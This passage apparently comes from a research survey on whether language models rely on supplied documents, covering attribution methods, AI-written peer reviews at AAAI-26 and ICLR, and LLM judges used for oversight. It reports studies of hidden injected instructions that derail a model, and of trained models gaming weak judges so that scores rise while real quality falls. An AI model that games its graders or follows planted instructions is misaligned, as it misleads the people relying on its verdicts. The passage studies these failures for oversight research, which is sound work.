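The same calculation can locate the influence within a document if the tester removes parts of it instead of the whole. Removing one sentence at a time requires as many runs as there are sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number by removing many at once:

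1. Split the document into sentences.
2. Make 32 or more versions of it, dropping each sentence from each version with a probability of one half.
3. For every version, compute the probability p of the original comment and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present, using a method (LASSO) that sets most of the weights to zero.
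5. Read each sentence's weight as its influence on the comment.

In one example, a Llama model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Using 32 shortened versions of the text, the method traced the answer mainly to two sentences. Few versions are enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. The number of versions needed grows mainly with the number of those sentences, and only slowly with the length of the document.

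Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the text that caused a statement from text that supports it. If a model falsely objects that the authors tested the spam filter only on English, a search for supporting text should find nothing, but their method, ContextCite, should find the passage on English mail that prompted the objection.

Researchers measure accuracy by removing further random sets of sentences and checking how well the fitted weights predict the ranking of the effects. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite across three open models and three collections of texts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also added hidden instructions to documents, which made the model give a wrong or useless response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence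 more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets contained only 20 and 22 texts.

The original experiments used texts of at most about 8,000 tokens, which is shorter than a typical conference paper. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes 32 times as much computation as writing the response. For a 15,000-word paper, the model has to process 32 random halves, or 240,000 words. The tester does these runs only once per review, because the same runs can be used for every sentence in it. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to test removing passages one by one, partly by using a smaller model, but loses some accuracy.

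A comment can also depend on the paper through something the model has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the birth date from the document hardly changes the probability of the second sentence. The problem is larger for models that reason before answering. If the model has already noted in its reasoning that the rival filter is ten years old, the same remark in the review stays probable without the paper, unless the tester removes the reasoning too.

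### When the document repeats itself

Removing a passage has little effect if the same fact appears elsewhere. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much this matters in long documents with charts and tables. One of their questions is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the source of the answer, 92%, but the number also appears in the text of that page and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34.

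Yuan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose answers appeared in several places. They first covered only the location listed in the benchmark, then every location they had found.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, listed location covered | Still correct, all locations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
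| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. A tester who covered only the listed location would have concluded that these answers didn't need it, and might have wrongly inferred that they didn't depend on the document. The samples are small, and some answers stayed correct even after the second step because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

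ContextCite also gives a sentence less weight when other sentences repeat its content. Suppose a comment's value in step 3 is 2 if the paper mentions the rival's age at least once and −4 if it doesn't. If only one sentence mentions it, that sentence gets a weight of 6. If two sentences do, removing either one alone doesn't change the value. Averaged over the four combinations of keeping or removing each sentence, the value is 2 when the first sentence is present and −1 when it is absent, so each sentence gets a weight of 3. With three such sentences, each gets only 1.5, because random removal seldom takes out all three. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in practice. When a fact had copies, all the copies together received about as much weight as a passage without copies, and the listed passage received about a third of that.

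This is a serious problem for scientific papers, which usually repeat their main claims. The remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. Software that did this automatically achieved 78% of the extra effect of covering every location on the researchers' LLM-compiled list. This method still can't identify which copy the model read.

### When the model already knows the content

A model's memory of a text acts like another copy that the tester can't remove. Trinh and colleagues studied this by training models further on cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models questions with six passages attached, three from those documents and three from documents not used in that training. They adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to predict which passages the model had already learned. The best result was 52% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The further training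 also changed which passages the methods ranked as most influential.

The 52% doesn't prove that the methods misjudged what the model used. The correct label recorded which set a passage came from, and a model may well read a passage whose content it also remembers. The test also kept only questions the model could answer without any passages, so removing either kind might have made little difference. But the result does show that a low weight is ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or the model may have already known its content. Testing with an unpublished paper avoids most of this ambiguity.

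### Attention and retrieval heads

When a model chooses its next token, its attention mechanism gives a weight to every earlier token. Many units, called heads, each compute their own set of weights. The passages with the most attention can serve as an estimate of which ones the model used, and finding them takes almost no extra computation. In the ContextCite experiments, attention averaged over all heads worked nearly as well as removing passages for a Llama model, but poorly for the small model Phi-3-mini.

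Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, improved on averaging attention across heads by learning how much weight to give each head. They removed random parts of each of 2,000 training texts 32 times. They then fitted one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicted the effects of the removals. This training took about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model. The trained method attributed new statements about as accurately as ContextCite with many removals, in less than half the time of a single run.

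Researchers can identify the role of some heads, such as retrieval heads, which copy words from far back in the text. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains that researchers find these heads with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must retrieve an answer hidden in a long text. A head counts as copying a token if it gives its highest attention weight to that token in the text just as the model writes it. The head's score is the share of the hidden answer that it copies this way. According to *DySCO* (2026), retrieval heads usually make up less than 5% of all heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) cites work in which disabling them, but not other heads, made answers about long texts much less factual.

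Active retrieval heads are good evidence that a model is quoting, but a review should do more than quote. A comment that calls the rival filter "ten years old" copies nothing from the paper if the paper gives only the year the filter came out. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) makes the same objection to the copying test, that it can miss heads involved in paraphrase and reasoning. It proposes selecting heads by how strongly they direct attention from a question to the relevant text. An open request for a review contains no such question, so it's less clear which attention to measure.

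### Probes for document or memory

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about what a model is doing from the model's activations. The simplest probe in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts whether an answer came from the supplied text or from memory. It multiplies each activation in the model's last layer by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability. The researchers put all examples from the same article in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe could not succeed by recognising the article. They also warn that a vague phrase such as "a country" may be more common around well-known facts. A probe could learn to detect the phrase instead of the source of the answer.

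*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations with and without a supplied passage, and used the difference to predict whether the passage had been in the model's original training data. Across nine open models, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods based only on the passage's probability.

These results don't show whether a particular answer came from memory because, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have seen a passage in training and still use the copy in its prompt. Their main test used older Wikipedia text for the familiar passages and newer text for the unfamiliar ones, so the probe may partly have detected the age of the text. The probe still worked when the researchers matched the passages by topic, but it failed on another collection, MIMIR.

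Even a very accurate probe would show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that researchers had already found activation patterns they could alter to make a model rely more on the document or on its memory. That left open whether a model uses those patterns when nobody alters them. The study therefore uses prompts that contradict the model's memory, for instance by calling a green object purple, and presents the claim with high or low authority. It swaps the relevant activations between the two versions to test whether those activations contribute to the model's choice.

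### Citations added after the answer

A model that answers from memory can still cite a passage that supports its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. If a model remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes it and then looks for a document that supports it, the citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader can't tell this from the sentence and citation alone.

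Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, which was trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. For each question, they gave it five Wikipedia passages and took a short cited statement from its answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin". They added the statement alone to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. The last column of the table covers only the runs in which the new answer again contained the statement, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

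| Passage that received the extra words | Questions | Model cited it for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| A passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model often attached a citation because the words matched. Its standard procedure makes this easy, since the model first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

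Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the figure applies to passages they had altered, not to the model's ordinary citations. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the passage the model had originally cited was still available. The model may have taken the answer from there and added a second citation. Removing the original passage as well would help separate these explanations. The study covers one model from 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

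A model reviewing a paper may make its usual request for more baselines and then add "see Table 2". A tester could measure how probable each part is with and without the paper. If removing the paper makes only the table reference less probable, the paper probably supplied the reference but not the criticism.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Most of these methods require access that companies often don't give. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that token probabilities are not always available, especially for proprietary models. Reading attention weights and activations requires access to the model itself.

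A tester can score a closed model's review with an open model, as Bouke did with existing answers, but this only measures how predictable the review is to the open model. *PromptNCE* (2026) examines another workaround, in which the tester asks a model for probability estimates in ordinary prompts and uses them to calculate how informative one text is about another. The model writes these estimates as text, so they may differ from the probability it would actually assign to the comment.

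Yuan and colleagues could include GPT-6.1 Sol in the experiment that covered passages and checked the new answer, because that method needs no special access to the model. ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, so they used Qwen3-4B for it.

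## What deployed review systems and their readers report

Authors who receive a machine-written review can only say whether it helped, what it got wrong and what it missed, because they can't measure the model's probabilities and don't see the review it would have written of another paper. Conferences have collected thousands of these opinions, and one conference has run a randomised trial in which a model advised human reviewers.

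### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system behind the AI reviews at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It ran on GPT-5 and reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review in under 24 hours, for less than $1 each. It handled each paper in five steps:

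1. A converter turned the PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because GPT-5 had misread both in early tests with the PDF alone. The model received both versions.
2. In separate stages, the model examined the paper's story (its problem, claimed gap and contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web to judge significance.
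3. It combined the findings into a draft.
4. It reread the draft against the paper and listed unsupported claims and factual problems.
5. It revised the draft.

The fourth step was the main safeguard for grounding. A second model then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language, but it didn't have the papers, so it couldn't catch false statements about them.

Each AI review appeared beside at least two human ones, carried a clear label and gave no score or recommendation. Authors and committee members could then fill in a questionnaire about any review, human or AI, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Biswas and colleagues give these differences between the average ratings:

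| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
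| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most frequent complaint in written comments was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. Other complaints were about nitpicking, length and misreadings.

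The questionnaire had no statement about whether a review was specific to the paper. One author volunteered that the review "engaged deeply with the technical and experimental aspects of the paper" and had spotted ambiguities in how the paper counted retained tokens, but also that it sometimes leaned toward "exhaustive checklists". The review's point about tokens is good evidence of engagement because few papers would prompt it, but the conference published only a couple of authors' comments like this one in full.

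### Who answered

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses and acknowledge that respondents selected themselves. They publish no response rate, but their counts set an upper limit:

| Respondents | Responses on AI reviews | Responses on human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Committee members, including area chairs | 1,434 | 1,325 |

Authors commented on the AI reviews of at most 2.5% of the papers, a figure that assumes every author response concerned a different paper. Committee members commented on at most 6.2%.

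Authors also supplied 29% of the responses on AI reviews but 65% of those on human reviews, and the overall averages pool authors with committee members. Suppose authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 0.5, whoever wrote it. The AI reviews would then average 0.36 and the human ones 0.17, a gap of nearly 0.2 with no difference in quality. The mix of respondents can't explain the whole gap on technical errors, and Biswas and colleagues report that the differences were larger among authors than among committee members. But it makes the smaller overall differences hard to interpret.

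Respondents knew which review came from a model, and more than half had expected it to be useful. Only the human reviewers gave scores, so authors whose papers were rejected may have blamed them for the rejection. But authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, which suggests that resentment doesn't fully explain the ratings.

Authors will notice if a review cites a table that doesn't exist. They are much less able to tell whether a correct comment came from reading their paper, and may welcome a stock request for baselines that happens to be right. The AAAI-26 system reported 64% of planted errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt, which is better evidence than authors' opinions that it used the papers.

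### Advice to human reviewers at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on the reviews at ICLR 2025 instead of the papers. It used five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted suggestions from the paper and the review, and the others merged, checked and formatted them. The system looked for vague comments, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received the suggestions privately about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore them.

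The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system gave feedback on 18,946 of these, classified 2,692 as needing none, and withheld feedback on 829 because its suggestions failed automatic quality tests. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

That comparison is slightly biased in favour of the feedback, because it leaves out selected reviews that were already good but keeps similar ones in the control group. Dividing the same 5,031 revisions by all the selected reviews gives 22.4%. The true revision rate is somewhat higher, because this count omits revisions by selected reviewers who received no feedback. The feedback therefore raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

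It is less certain whether the revisions were more specific. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the 89% doesn't apply to all revisions or to all reviews that received feedback. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted fewer than one suggestion in five, and being selected for feedback lengthened reviews by only about 14 words on average.

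The published examples also show that a reviewer can make a comment more specific without reading the paper more closely. One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that Table 3 appeared to contain results for Llama 2. The reviewer changed the question to "How is the performance on Llama3 with the alpaca dataset?" The original question suggested that the reviewer had missed the table. The new one is more specific and no longer suggests this, but the reviewer could have written it from the feedback alone. Another reviewer pasted in two questions that the system had offered as examples. A third, by contrast, expanded a one-line objection about an assumption into a paragraph that compared the paper with two earlier works and cited an appendix in one of them.

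### How often human reviews are vague

The trial also gives a rough baseline for human reviewers. The system suggested improvements to 88% of the selected reviews, usually to three or four comments in each, and most suggestions asked for more specific criticism. This overstates the problem, because the system also made suggestions about good comments. For example, it called one reviewer's question about a proof "excellent" and then proposed making it more actionable. Thakkar and colleagues note a much lower figure from the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where authors flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mainly for vague or superficial criticism. Authors probably don't report every vague review, so the two figures are best treated as loose upper and lower limits.

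A later survey of the same reviewers shows that volunteer samples can mislead. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, recruited 51 ICLR reviewers through mailing lists, social media and flyers. Of these, 56.9% said they had revised a review after the feedback, more than twice the rate in the trial. People who had used the feedback were probably more likely to answer, though some respondents may also have misremembered, and some had probably received feedback on several reviews. Even this group rated the feedback's usefulness at only 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 7, not significantly above the neutral midpoint.

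### Generated reviews at a conference and a journal

Fichtl and colleagues avoided the problem of volunteers by generating reviews themselves and comparing them with the human reviews of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. The generated reviews played no part in any decision.

The results depend heavily on the measure. As the LLM judge, GPT-5 gave its own ICLR reviews an average of 6.7 out of 7 and the human reviews 3.5. GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised at ICLR, while a single human review covered 27% of those the other human reviews raised. At *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33% and 14%. But when Fichtl and colleagues limited every review to the number of weaknesses a human typically raises, GPT-5 and the human reviewers covered about the same share.

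GPT-5 covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential and only 12% of the minor ones, so its reviews contained more than trivia. However, essential concerns may also be the most common across papers, and a long generic list would then cover many of them. Fichtl and colleagues didn't match the reviews with the wrong papers, as Liang and colleagues had done for GPT-4, so the coverage figures don't rule out generic comments as the explanation.

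The models also differed greatly. Llama gave accepted papers an average score of 8.00 out of 10 and rejected papers 8.03, so its scores did not separate the two groups. The averages were 7.29 and 6.41 for GPT-5, and 5.18 and 3.65 for human reviewers. Fichtl and colleagues also searched the reviews for stock criticisms, such as requests for a "hyperparameter sensitivity" analysis. Depending on the phrase, these appeared in 9 to 37 of Llama's 50 reviews and in at most 8 of GPT-5's. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews. A finding about "AI reviews" may therefore be wrong for a particular system.

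### How many reviews are machine-written

Estimates of how common machine-written reviews are vary partly because they count different things:

| Quantity | Estimate | Cited or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Review text at major conferences that shows signs of model use | 6.5% to 16.9% | Fichtl and colleagues |
| ICLR 2024 reviewers who used a model to help write reviews | 10.6% | Thakkar and colleagues |
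| ICLR 2026 reviews labelled as fully AI-generated | 21% (15,899 of 75,800) | Baumann and colleagues |
| Reviewers who said in a 2025 survey that they use AI in peer review | 53% | Fichtl and colleagues |

The 21% comes from detection software made by the company Pangram. In a post about papers submitted to its position-paper track, NeurIPS explains that a Pangram score of 100% means that every word lies in a stretch of text that the software classifies as containing some AI-generated writing, so a model need not have written every word. The post cites tests in which the software wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of human texts.

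Some of this use breaks the rules, which vary by venue. Baumann and colleagues report that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The conference flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. Of the 63 AI conferences that Fichtl and colleagues surveyed, 32 allowed limited use of language models, 13 prohibited it, 17 had no policy, and AAAI ran its own system. Of 48 medical journals, 28 prohibited it.

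A detector of AI authorship looks for signs of who wrote the words, not for whether the comments depend on the paper. Even a perfect one would flag all 22,977 AI-written reviews at AAAI-26, including the one that pointed out how a paper counted tokens, and clear a human reviewer who asked for more baselines after reading only the title. It might also flag someone who studied a paper for a day and had a model polish the notes.

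In Baumann and colleagues' data, the two are only loosely related. They compared ICLR 2026 reviews of different papers and found an average similarity of 0.486 among fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the rest. This difference is small relative to the spread, so a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews only about 58% of the time. The gap was much larger in their simulation, where they compared each AI review only with the same model's reviews of other papers. Reviewers at the conference presumably used various models and prompts, and some may have added their own notes.

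### The dispute over deployment

The case for AI reviews starts with the workload. AAAI-26 received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. Biswas and colleagues argue that their system already gives technically useful help at this scale, and that its strengths complement those of human reviewers. Some respondents also valued the AI review as an impartial check on careless or malicious human reviews. Fichtl and colleagues support a more limited role, in which reviewers form their own opinion before checking the model's list for points they missed.

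Baumann and colleagues argue that current AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They say a review system must preserve the diversity of reviewers' opinions and be hard for authors to game, and they conclude that current systems fail on both counts. In their experiments, AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did, and an automatic rewrite costing about 25 cents raised the scores AI reviewers gave a paper.

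In reply to the objection that human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent, they distinguish scattered errors from shared ones. If three human reviewers each have an even chance of missing a flaw, independently of the others, all three will miss it one time in eight. If a model has the same even chance, three of its reviews may all miss the flaw nearly half the time, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, but a blind spot in a single system can affect every paper at a conference.

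Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions better than AI scores did, with an AUC of 0.82 compared to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5). Area chairs based their decisions partly on the human scores, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

These arguments apply most directly to systems that replace reviewers or influence scores. The AAAI-26 reviews did neither, and Baumann and colleagues say their position is consistent with the pilot's finding that human and AI reviews are complementary. Two careful readers may also object to the same serious flaw, so similar reviews don't necessarily indicate poor engagement.

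Researchers disagree more sharply about whether to keep prompts secret. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the prompts of any AI tool they use so that outsiders can audit it. Biswas and colleagues withheld theirs to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to the system. Both concerns are reasonable, but secrecy offers limited protection if a general rewrite raises a paper's scores even when its authors haven't seen the prompt.

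In a survey cited by Baumann and colleagues, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. Of the AAAI-26 respondents, 61.5% expected AI reviews to be useful in future. These results don't necessarily conflict, since the questions and respondents differed and a person can find a review useful without wanting it to have official status. ICML 2026 avoided part of the dispute by offering authors AI feedback before the submission deadline. According to ICML, the programme covered about 4,500 papers, and only the authors saw the feedback.

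Newer experiments address some weaknesses of the surveys. In its 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without a model, with open-ended help or with structured help. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing what help, if any, each reviewer had. In a study at the 2026 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, authors answer questions about AI reviews that played no part in the decision. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) aims to compare the reviews' usefulness and factual accuracy.

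Neither design tests whether a review depended on the paper. Researchers could test this in an author survey by including some reviews that a model wrote from the title and abstract alone, without telling the authors which ones. If authors rated those reviews as highly as the others, their approval would be weak evidence that the model had used the rest of the paper.

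## Whether models that grade other work read what they grade

An author can ignore a generic AI review, but when a model is used to oversee the work of another model or a person, someone relies on its verdict, often without reading the work. The verdict may be a single word or number, with no details to check against the document. If five answers in a hundred are faulty, a model that passes everything is right 95% of the time and catches none of the faulty answers.

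Developers also use verdicts as rewards in training. In one common method, a model writes several answers to the same request, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Because only the differences between the scores matter, the model learns nothing when every answer gets the same score. If the scores depend on length or tone, the model learns to write in whatever length or tone scores highest.

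In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to predict the scores of a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the small judges to train other models. Models trained with judges that scored answers without reasoning first got higher and higher scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. The small judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set predicted this poorly. Liu and colleagues also found that automatic graders can give high marks to answers that don't attempt the task.

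### A test with replaced standards

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that has been replaced by a newer one. The test used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. The official index lists which RFC replaced which, so nobody had to label the answers by hand.

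The researchers drew 48 cases from the index in which a newer RFC replaced an older one. Each question asks which document specifies something on a given date, and the answer names one RFC. The judge receives the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but nothing in the abstracts states that one replaced the other. In one case, the answer cites RFC 6312, a July 2011 document on mobile networks. RFC 6342, from August 2011, has the same title and abstract, and the judge has to infer that it replaced RFC 6312.

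A judge could catch all 48 faults by objecting to everything, so each fault comes with three correct answers:

| Answer | Correct? | What kind of judge gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fault: cites the replaced document | No | One that passes everything |
| Control: cites the newer document | Yes | One that objects to everything |
| Date control: cites the older document, for a date before the newer one existed | Yes | One that flags every old document |
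| Decoy: cites a document that a newer one amends but does not replace | Yes | One that flags any document with a newer neighbour |

The fault and its date control contain the same citation and differ only in the date, so the pair is a counterfactual edit. A fault counts as caught only if the judge names the cited document and says that a later one had replaced it. The rule is needed because judges often object to something else. With both texts, Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 controls, but none of its objections was that the document was out of date.

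### When the record has gaps

Systems that check citations often also give the judge a record of amendments. When Shah and colleagues added a line from a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A program that only looked up the documents in the record would have caught them all, so this result is weak evidence that the judges used the texts.

The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record at random. For these 24 faults, the record listed the replaced document as "in force", although both abstracts were still in the prompt. They also presented the same incomplete record in three other ways. The table gives the number of these 24 faults that each judge caught:

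| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the record than without it. Across all 48 faults, Gemini caught 25 with the incomplete record, one more than the lookup program would have. No one could have found the problem from a log of what entered the context, because both texts were there every time.

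The statement "no replacement recorded" accurately described the record, but it restored few of the lost catches. It was enough to stop judges from reporting what they could otherwise infer from the texts.

The judges raised no objection to most of the faults they missed. They may have noticed the conflict but had no place to report it, since the reply form didn't list it as a possible reason. When Shah and colleagues added that reason in a later, exploratory run, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. The original form therefore partly explains why Gemini didn't report the conflicts, much as strict output rules partly explained why GPT-5.2 didn't mention missing charts.

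The models had some reason to trust the record, since the prompt called it an "amendment record lookup" and gave no hint of gaps. The record also prevented false alarms. With only the texts, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 decoys and Gemini flagged 6, but neither flagged any when given the record.

From the texts alone, Gemini missed 5 of 48 faults, or about 10%. With the record, it missed almost exactly the faults that the record omitted. Roughly, then, the record would reduce Gemini's misses as long as it omitted fewer than about one replacement in nine. For GPT-5.5, which used the texts better, the limit is about one in fifteen. But the faults that a judge still missed would mostly be those absent from the record, where a second check is most needed.

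### What the warning restored

With the warning, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught about as many faults as they had from the texts alone. The recovery was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude had lost only 8 catches, too few for its recovery to reach significance. False alarms also returned, with GPT-5.5 flagging 8 decoys and Gemini 6, the same numbers as with no record.

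Shah and colleagues infer that the judges switched from one source to the other instead of weighing the two. They argue that a judge weighing the evidence would have no reason to flag more decoys, because the record is correct about those. But the judge can't tell which lines are correct, so if it learns that some replacements are missing from the record, it should trust every "in force" line somewhat less. The false alarms did return in full, however, which supports their inference. Even an incomplete record is some evidence, so a judge that took it into account should have ended up between the two levels.

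### Old documents and similar documents

In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults from the texts, about as many as the commercial judges did in the main test. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, where the same citation was correct. It was flagging old documents whatever the date, which the catch rate alone would not have shown. When the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, it flagged only 5 of the controls. The four judges in the main test flagged at most 3.

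Shah and colleagues suggest that those judges may have used a subtler shortcut, treating resemblance between two documents as a sign that one replaced the other. Given only the texts, each judge flagged between 6 and 9 decoys, and in every case the two documents had nearly identical titles. Some of these flags are defensible, because the newer document introduced a new version of the same protocol. The judges missed more faults when the replacement's title differed from the original's. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 such faults, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. Resemblance is a good sign of replacement for RFCs, since a new version usually repeats much of the old abstract, but an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the contract.

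The test covers only one type of error, citing a document that another has entirely replaced. The judges read only abstracts, so the results don't show whether they would notice a changed clause in a full document. A second random set of 24 missing replacements, half of which were also in the first set, gave similar losses for every judge. The gaps in real records are probably less random, with the most recent amendments missing, for example. The three commercial judges also now have successors.

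Two of the newer documents have the change in their titles, for example "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". Gemini still missed both when the incomplete record was present, which suggests that the abstracts' difficulty was not the main problem.

### Judges that overrule the reference

In other tests, judges rely too little on the supplied material. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped the reference answers that judges use for grading. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced "Gianluigi Buffon" with "Joyce John II", who is not a footballer. The judge then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. Its instructions made the supplied reference the standard, so it should have accepted the first and rejected the second.

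When the reference answers to science questions were replaced with randomly chosen ones, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and the most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is much smaller in at least one newer model.

The judges' own knowledge seems to cause the difference, which almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that the judge believed to be right. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, though the same request helped when the false reference was plausible.

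A judge that refuses to call a false answer correct isn't always a bad judge. But references often contain things the judge can't know, such as a recent change in the law, and a judge that overrules such a reference is grading from memory. The judges here neglected the reference in favour of what they remembered, much as the judges in the RFC test neglected the texts in favour of the record. In both tests, a verdict could look normal without depending on the material it was supposed to check.

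### Edits that should change the verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied both neutral and counterfactual edits to single claims. The seven judges had to decide whether a claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers report two numbers:

S = share of neutral edits after which the verdict stayed the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changed

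Both S and R are necessary, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S and an R of zero. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose the cut-off between verdicts to compare judges at similar values of S. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges kept their verdict after nearly all the neutral edits, but also after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it.

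Three people judged whether an edit made a claim go further than its evidence, without knowing which version was edited. This avoided using one model to decide what another should have noticed. A majority confirmed 246 of the 288 relevant edits. The three disagreed so often about two kinds of supposedly neutral edit, both of which added words to the claim, that the researchers dropped them.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
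|---|---|
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general property | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Changing word order, tone or layout (neutral) | 2.9% to 8.4% |

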